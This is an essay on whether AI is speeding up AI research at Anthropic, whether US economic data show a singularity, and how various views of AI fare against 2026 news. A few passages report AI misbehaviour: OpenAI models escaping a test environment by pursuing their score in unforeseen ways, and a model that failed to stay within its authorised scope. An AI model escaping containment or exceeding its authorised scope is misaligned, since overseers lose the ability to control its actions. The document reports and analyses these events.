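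Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card (the document describing a model's tests) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change.

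METR was confident that training compute had not caused the speed-up, because compute had not grown any faster than before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the study for the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

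The 80 per cent is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large effect, given that employees told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR also saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own count, which found that Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work end to end in August, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

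The 80 per cent figure is much harder to check than the 1.9. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to cut anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining evidence is suggestive. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and researchers told METR that Claude had greatly sped up their work. One described giving it ten ideas at a time to see which worked. But the timing is weak support for a figure as specific as 80 per cent, and METR itself thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

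In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He argued that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and investors might well have welcomed news of rapid progress, so its agreement adds little evidence. METR has less at stake. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

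METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic, such as a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas, and found none significant enough to prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed most of this analysis too, so outsiders can't use it to choose between Ho and Whitfill's low estimates of the loop's strength and the higher ones.

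### Other explanations for the break

The most direct challenge to the 1.9 figure came from Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, after allowing for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) similarly redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well.

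Neither analysis eliminates the speed-up. At 1.4 times the old pace, Anthropic would need about eight and a half months to make what used to be a year's progress, and at 1.9 times a little over six. METR rejects the more sceptical reading, that there was only a jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher whom Rodriguez quotes, replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence it could publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. This may be true, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see.

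nostalgebraist accepts the break but doubts that AI research assistants caused it. When the industry's best scores began rising twice as fast in 2024, the change came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then their slope doubled too. Nobody credits coding assistants with the break of 2024, since they weren't yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Each company would then have sped up once, for the same reason, and the industry would not have sped up twice.

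This is the best alternative explanation because it accounts for the size of the change without relying on secret evidence. It also fits the public index, which has risen at a fairly constant rate since 2024. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. Another possible explanation, according to METR, is that Anthropic's rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced that it was right.

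If the cause is a late gain from reinforcement learning, the rate of progress should rise once and then stay level, or fall back as the method runs out of easy improvements. If the cause is AI assistance, the rate should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again, which favours AI assistance, but the public can't examine most of that evidence.

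The scores may also be an imperfect measure of progress. The AECI consists of tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's rate of progress may also have been unusually low between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later rate look more impressive. But the index may understate some changes. Scores on mathematical tests haven't started rising much faster, even though models have gone from solving set exercises to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

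### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates the difference in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Effective compute grows through better software and through more training compute. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the growth. If the total doubles while the contribution of compute stays the same, software has to contribute three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
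2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra estimates that it has reached about ten times.

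Cotra compares a tenfold increase in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one.

She notes that the answer is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. According to The Indian Express, employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the whole company's.

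The agreement also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at a third. The second step then requires cubing instead of squaring, so the necessary increase is 8 to 27 times, even before ideas get harder to find. Either AI has made Anthropic's researchers faster than almost anyone believes, or chips limit research less than their share of the cost suggests, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. We can't tell which from METR's study. The second possibility would strengthen the case for a runaway, and the third would weaken it.

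Cotra expects the speed-up to compound by default, as better models speed up researchers further. In a simple version that Rodriguez describes, two years of progress take one year, then six months, three months and six weeks. Solomonoff's computers sped up in the same way, so the same question about generation time arises. One break in one company's trend can't show that the intervals will keep halving.

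### Where Anthropic says it stands

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, namely two years of progress in one at the old pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the comparison is with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and with what the company would expect without AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy also says that doubling the productivity of researchers isn't enough. The company's published assessments moved quickly over the autumn:

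| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Pace up by less than a factor of 2 | Zinner |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Pace up by at least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic may "imminently" meet the threshold | Zinner |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Pace about doubled | METR |
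| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model probably doesn't meet the threshold | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold | Zinner |

The August figure was close to the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in the unredacted risk report. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

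The determination of 10 November is weaker than it sounds, because it is a prediction that outsiders can't yet evaluate. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and said explicitly that it was not based on what it had observed in current ones. The policy sensibly allows this, since a company that waited for proof would act too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But it doesn't say in the filing which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

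They will be able to test it against Epoch's index. At 15 points a year, the best public score should rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 182 in September 2027. If Anthropic is level with the leaders and keeps up the doubled pace that METR found, and if the two indexes use similar scales, the score should instead reach about 195. A score well above that would be evidence that the pace is still rising. Deliberate delays would complicate the comparison, but losing two months at the faster pace would lower the score by only about 5 points. If the score is near 182 and Anthropic hasn't held back its best models, nostalgebraist's explanation will look better than METR's.

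## Whether the acceleration shows in the economy

Even if Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old pace, the economy may grow no faster than before. Output depends on many kinds of work, so AI could improve explosively at some of them while the rest limit total output. Economic growth is therefore a test of whether AI has transformed the world outside the laboratories, but a much weaker guide to what is about to happen inside them.

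### The part of the work that stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 per cent of the work. If that part becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 20 days. It can't go more than five times faster, however good the AI gets at its part.

Most of the gain also comes early. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 28 days, which saves 72. If AI then becomes another ten times faster, the project takes just under 21 days, which saves only seven more. The two improvements would look the same size on a logarithmic chart of AI speed.

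The economy gains much more when AI can do a wider range of tasks than when it gets better at the ones it already does best. If AI could do 90 per cent of the work instead of 80, the limit would rise from five times faster to ten. The lopsided progress that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely would therefore have a disappointing effect on output.

The example assumes that every project needs the same amount of slow work. In practice, when one input gets cheap, people look for ways to use more of it and less of the expensive ones. How far they can do this determines whether the limit is firm.

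### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed a theory of the singularity, which he defined as economic growth of more than 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the economy doubles in less than four years. He began by observing that "the economy does not run on bits alone". People can't eat the output of their phones, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

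The effect on growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose computing makes up 2 per cent of spending and its price falls by 10 per cent a year, so that it adds about 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. If the elasticity is 1.25, people buy so much more computing that its share of spending rises to 2.6 per cent after ten years, and it then adds 0.26 points. If the elasticity is 0.75, the share shrinks to about 1.6 per cent, and computing adds less to growth even though its price keeps falling at the same rate.

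The effect is stronger in production, because computers help make more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and computing capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers eventually receive only a tiny share of total income. With an elasticity below 1, growth in income per person falls towards zero.

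Nordhaus derived seven signs that should accompany an approaching singularity and checked them against American data, mostly up to 2012 or 2014. The last column of the table shows how they apply to 2025 and 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on the goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative: shifts in spending slowed growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Can't be read yet |
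| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative: a slight downward trend since 1949 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Positive: up by 0.4 to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Negative: 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Can't be read yet |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | Negative: it grew slightly more slowly | Can't be read yet |
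| Information capital makes up more and more of all capital | Positive: from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Can't be read yet, but probably positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Negative: 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests were negative. For the two positive ones, he extended the trends to see when they would reach the level that goes with 20 per cent growth in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach it around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near, but called this conclusion tentative and hoped others would keep the tests up to date.

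A negative result on these tests today is strong evidence that no singularity has arrived, but rather weak evidence that none will. Nordhaus's simulated economy looks ordinary for decades before growth takes off. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* also points out that growth accelerates in his simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus was asking whether steadily cheaper computing would gradually take over production, whereas Good and Vinge were worried about machines that speed up innovation itself. If automated research raised the yearly improvement from 10 per cent to 50, the trends up to 2012 would have given no warning.

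### The same tests in 2026

American productivity is growing at a normal rate. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years. But newmoney's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the same figures, gives the same 2.2 per cent as the average since 1947.

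The 3.6 per cent in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the rate was 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 per cent two quarters later. Growth over whole years is more informative, and for all private business it slowed from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, has a mundane explanation for the good years, which is that companies hired too fast in 2022, output per hour fell, and it has been recovering since.

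Believers can find more support in capital's share of income. Workers received 53.0 per cent of what these businesses produced in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counted everything except pay as capital income, so by his definition capital's share is 47 per cent. At the pace he projected, it would reach 80 per cent in about 70 years, close to his original date.

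But the recent pace is much faster. In the year to the second quarter, labour costs per unit of output in private business rose 1.4 per cent while prices rose 4.7 per cent, so labour's share must have shrunk by about 3 per cent, or 1.7 percentage points. If that continued, capital's share would reach 80 per cent in the mid-2040s. A single year is a poor basis for a forecast, but the method is also a poor guide to dates, since it gives 2096 or 2046 depending on the period chosen.

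AI probably did not cause the fall in labor's share of income either. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the decline from 2001. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) finds that profits have risen in most industries since 2019. They rose 303 per cent in computers and electronics, but 590 per cent in fossil fuels.

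AI can also raise capital's share of income without replacing anybody. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that technology companies now earn about 30 per cent of the profits of S&P 500 companies, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic, largely because of the AI boom. These technology companies employ few people. Google's parent company, for example, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. When customers spend more on chips and cloud computing, income moves towards such companies, and labour's share falls even if every worker elsewhere keeps the same job. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests in the same article that AI may also be having a direct effect, because it does some of the tasks of highly paid people, who might then have to settle for lower-paid jobs.

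Wages don't fit an approaching singularity. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0 per cent in the year to the third quarter, after falling 0.1 per cent in the year to the second. Nordhaus adjusted instead for the prices of what businesses sell, and on that measure pay in private business fell by about 1 per cent in the year to the second quarter. In his model, workers' share of income shrinks while total income grows faster and faster. American workers' share is shrinking in 2026, but total income is growing at its usual rate. This combination is easier to explain by weak bargaining power, as the economist Elise Gould does, than by an approaching singularity.

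The boom is unmistakable only in investment. HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正*, a Japanese news report, says that US business investment grew at a yearly rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter, its third quarter in a row of double-digit growth. This helped to push growth in the whole economy to 4.3 per cent, the fastest in three years but well short of 20 per cent. Nor does this growth show that AI has raised productivity, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.

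One strong quarter of investment can't settle the tests that involve capital, because they require estimates of the total stock of equipment and its quality-adjusted price. Nordhaus used annual figures, and 2026 isn't over. Even with a full year of figures, the price test could mislead. If better software makes each chip more valuable while chips stay scarce, chip prices should rise, as Todd argued. The test might then come out negative at the start of a real acceleration.

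Official statistics may miss some of the output that AI adds, but the error would have to be enormous to hide a singularity. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, claimed that the statistics missed output from earlier digital products, and Nordhaus took the claim seriously. He found that businesses bought about three-quarters of information technology, and when it helps an airline fly more passengers with the same planes, the gain appears in the airline's output. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5 per cent of the economy, so even if statisticians understated productivity growth there by 10 points a year, total growth would be only 0.25 points too low. (Nordhaus's working paper gives 0.025, apparently a slip.) The error may be larger today, because consumers get a good deal of AI free or nearly free.

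### From more code to more software

One reason for the ordinary productivity figures is that most American companies still don't use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026 that the share using it had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on a Census Bureau question whose wording stayed the same. Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of those with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The survey relies on companies' own answers, but they had little reason to play down their success.

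Programming should be the best case for AI, since models are unusually good at it and programmers adopted them early. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effects at successive stages of software development. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent and there was no corresponding increase in downloads.

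The arithmetic of the 100-day project fits these numbers. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, then coding was about 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent. This calculation is rough, because the 180 per cent increase is the top of the range and people who write more code aren't necessarily finishing the same job sooner. The missing downloads suggest another bottleneck, which is that users have limited time for new programs however fast those programs are written.

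The employment figures also show no dramatic change. According to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report*, the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment was only 4 per cent. The monthly job count is too noisy for a loss that small to mean much, and layoffs had hardly changed in September. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics speculated that AI was holding down pay, because raises in services had diverged from those in goods industries.

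The evidence is clearer for young workers. In an August study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, companies are using it in place of beginners while keeping their experienced staff. That would be serious for beginners but a small change in the workforce as a whole.

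### Why so little has changed

Noah Smith writes on Noahpinion that "the world remains much the same". The simplest conclusion is that the singularity isn't happening. If greater-than-human intelligence is already here, as he believes, and it transforms everything it is applied to, we should see productivity growth above 2 per cent.

How much this counts against a future singularity depends on the reason. If bottlenecks are to blame, as Teslo thinks, output could surge once AI or anything else removes them. Smith considers a more radical explanation from the AI researcher François Chollet, that intelligence has diminishing returns. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. Smith's own example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman at mathematics but gives ordinary advice about where to have lunch,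 perhaps because the available facts don't contain a much better answer. If most valuable work is like that, smarter models will add little to output even after every bottleneck is gone, and an intelligence explosion could happen without causing explosive economic growth.

Chollet may be right about lunch, but AI doesn't have to be cleverer than people to raise productivity. Smith points out that a company can get more work done by building more data centres and robots. Robots can also do physical work that chatbots can't do, which would speed up the slow 20 per cent in the example of the project. AI might also learn practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Few if any rivals can match the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip-making machines, and no single employee knows how to make them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among the staff. Smith,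 like Reed, imagines recording people at work and having AI use the recordings to suggest improvements. All of this needs equipment, trials and time, so it is unsurprising that it doesn't show in the figures for 2026.

In his later essay on Noahpinion, Smith questions whether steady progress in AI should produce steady growth. If AI spreads in the brief local bursts he describes, as electrification did, an economy where AI is not yet useful enough in most industries would look much like the present one.

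Suppose the economy consists of twenty equal industries, and each doubles its productivity over the two years after AI becomes good enough for it. If one industry reaches that threshold every year, two are growing rapidly at any time, and together they add about 4 percentage points to annual growth. If ten reach it in the same year, they add about 20 points a year for two years, enough to meet Nordhaus's definition of an economic singularity, and then growth falls back. The size of the effect therefore depends on how closely the bursts cluster. But even one industry growing this fast would add about 2 points, and the American figures show no such increase. Either no large industry has crossed the threshold yet, or the gains are much smaller than a doubling.

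Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for now of why productivity growth hasn't accelerated, but it shouldn't be used indefinitely. If the share of American companies using AI keeps rising by about 6 points a year, it will pass half in 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect only gradual gains by then, while anyone who believes a singularity has already begun should expect far more. If productivity is still growing by about 2 per cent a year when most companies use AI, slow adoption will no longer explain the lack of acceleration.

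## How well the singularity works as a guide to the news

Productivity figures may not show until 2031 whether AI is transforming the economy, and people have to make sense of the news in the meantime. A model is useful for this if it yields predictions, if events could count against it, and if it helps people decide what to do. These tests can be used to compare the singularity with two other views of AI: that its progress is fast but steady, and that it is a normal technology.

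### Four events of 2026

People who think a singularity is under way believe that AI already speeds up AI research, and that each speed-up will bring a larger one. They should expect the rate of progress to keep rising, and they are wrong if it levels off. The steady view, roughly that of Naam and Smith, is that new AI systems will keep breaking records at about the present pace. A lasting rise in that pace, without a matching rise in spending, would be strong evidence against the steady view.

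Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view is mostly about what happens after an invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post that sets out their assumptions, explains that on this view researchers need feedback from real use to make much more progress. Its example is Waymo, which after twenty years of development and painstaking road trials still didn't offer self-driving trips on freeways or in snow in 2025. If many industries changed drastically within a year or two, the view would be wrong. But the view is harder to grade than the other two because it is partly advice. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choices that would keep change gradual, so they could blame a faster change on people who chose otherwise.

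In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim that every polynomial map of a certain kind has a polynomial inverse. Shivam quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard calling it "a big day". Believers in the singularity would have expected something like it in 2026, but so would believers in steady progress, because AI had been getting better at hard mathematics for years. The normal-technology view gave less reason to expect it but didn't exclude it. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam revealed little about its ability to practise law, and a counterexample likewise reveals little about the rest of a mathematician's job.

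The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in the same month impressed people more, but it does even less to show which of the three views is right. James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, took it as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge thought the models had pursued the score they were told to pursue, in ways their makers hadn't foreseen. Riemer and Peter blame what they call anthropomorphic seduction, in which we imagine that the systems have minds because they talk like us, and so mistake bad security for an awakening. All three views allow for powerful software that its makers control badly, but they differ on what comes next. A believer should expect later escapes to happen with the ordinary safeguards switched on, and to be harder for operators to stop.

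In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. The normal-technology view predicted this best, since it expects poor reliability to delay products long after the underlying ability exists. The steady view offers little basis for predicting a single release. Believers can argue that the model was too dangerous to sell, but Vinge's argument that competitors never hold back would have led them to expect a launch.

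METR's November report found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and credited AI with most of the change. It is the only one of the four events that the singularity view predicted and the steady view didn't, but it still surprised many believers in the singularity. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), calculates that the report implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

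### Why most news changes little

A reader can calculate how much an event should change her mind. Suppose she starts by giving the singularity view a 20 per cent chance of being right, the steady view 50 and the normal-technology view 30. She multiplies each figure by the chance of the event if that view is right, then rescales the three results to add up to 100 per cent. All the inputs below are invented.

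| View | Starting odds | Chance of a famous proof by AI | Odds after the proof | Chance of faster progress without extra compute | Odds after that measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity under way | 20% | 0.9 | 26% | 0.6 | 68% |
| Fast but steady | 50% | 0.8 | 57% | 0.1 | 28% |
| Normal technology | 30% | 0.4 | 17% | 0.02 | 3% |

For the proof, the three products are 0.18, 0.40 and 0.12, which add up to 0.70, and 0.18 is 26 per cent of that. The last column also begins from the starting odds. The believer was 90 per cent sure of the proof and was right, but his view gains only 6 points because a rival had predicted the proof almost as confidently. The steady view gains more. Rivals also predict most other AI news almost as confidently as the believer does.

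The measured rise in the rate of progress moves the odds much further because its chances differ under the three views. Only the ratios between those chances affect the odds, so a result that is unlikely under every view can still favour the one under which it is most likely. If all three chances in the table for this measurement were a fifteenth as large, which would put the believers' at 4 per cent, as in the August forecast, the final odds would be the same.

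The weak point is the 0.1, which assumes that a world of steady progress would rarely produce such a measurement. Nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning after OpenAI had already had one, is consistent with steady progress. So is the explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam cites a finding by Imas and Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If the reader finds these explanations plausible and raises the last two chances to 0.4 and 0.2, the probability of the singularity view falls from 68 per cent to 32.

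A reader should also count measurements that point the other way, which get less attention. According to Naam, the real research tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time are about nine minutes long inside Google and about 16 inside OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores imply tasks 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. Suppose the three views had given this slower growth chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the reader had reached 68 per cent for the singularity, she would fall to 45, about level with the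 steady view.

News of faster growth is not always evidence that progress is accelerating. Todd notes that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

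Release dates are another example. Shivam cites figures compiled by Forbes in which Anthropic took 444 days to get from one leading model to the next, then 186, then 73. Each gap is about 0.4 times the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many models would have appeared within the next seven weeks. Instead the gaps in 2026 have averaged roughly 60 days. Companies also decide what counts as a new version, partly for marketing reasons, so the shrinking gaps were poor evidence of faster progress.

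### What the singularity view gets right

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth, and anyone who takes the singularity seriously has at least practised doing it. In an experiment published in 1975 as *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked for its value five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the right answer was around 22,000. Someone who kept adding the latest yearly rise would have said 613. In tests like this it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor daily experience with growth processes helped. Wagenaar and a colleague, Timmers, later found that showing people more data points didn't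 help either.

Something similar may have happened in 2025. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), commentators spent much of that year asking whether AI was slowing down, while METR's time horizon for the best model rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. The advances were mostly in coding agents, which few people use, and models were already good enough for the questions people typically ask ChatGPT. People also get used to new abilities, which Bengio and colleagues think makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

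The experiments are evidence against straight-line thinking, but they aren't evidence for the singularity over steady progress, which is also exponential when measured in effective compute. They also used series that really were exponential. A person who has learned to expect exponential growth everywhere will do badly on an S-curve, and psychologists could probably design an experiment to show that too.

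The more distinctive strength of the singularity view is that it draws attention to feedback, in which AI helps to build better AI. In an Anthropic experiment that Shivam describes, Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety and closed 97 per cent of the gap between a starting method and the best achievable result. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. A reader who follows AI through its products could easily have missed this result, but someone looking for feedback would have seen at once that it mattered more than most launches. They would also have wanted to know how much help the agents had. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic also says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

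### The case against it as a guide

Critics complain that every advance seems to confirm the singularity, and this complaint fits Altman's gentle version best. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole and says that someone falling in would "glide over the hole's event horizon" without noticing. This seems to support their complaint, but a physicist could use the hole's mass to work out beforehand where the horizon was, and people can likewise agree in advance on what would count as a singularity. Bostrom thinks today's AI shows only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement because it doesn't keep learning. He compares it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

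Belief can also make people careless about evidence. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart of time horizons persuades even experts because it gives a "sheen of rigor" to a story they already accept. METR has openly acknowledged that its tasks suit automatic scoring, rarely penalize mistakes and never involve other agents. Reporters also exaggerate the result. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The chart shows a doubling in the length of software tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows what "twice as good" would mean. Still, these are faults in how people use the chart. Believers would have been embarrassed if the curve had flattened at any time since 2019, but it got steeper.

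In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives who announce the singularity have said what they mean by it. He tries several definitions and finds that today's AI meets none of them. One is technology beyond human control, but we can still switch the machines off. Another is the abundance that Musk promises, which hasn't arrived, and a third is the merging of people with computers that Kurzweil imagines, which hasn't happened either. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses a list of ten things such a machine should be able to do, taken from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, AI can do at most two of them.

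Marcus is right about all of these definitions, though he is judging a list he made himself. Altman can reply that he claimed something weaker, an acceleration that has begun and that AI is contributing to. That defence works, but it doesn't explain why he chose such a strong word. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he didn't think even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman expects AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Other phrases in the debate are just as ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who observed that some people use "losing control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

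The solution is to name a milestone that people could recognise. Lifland and colleagues use the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. The test is imperfect because no company will ever face exactly that choice, but a company that still needs its human researchers clearly hasn't passed it.

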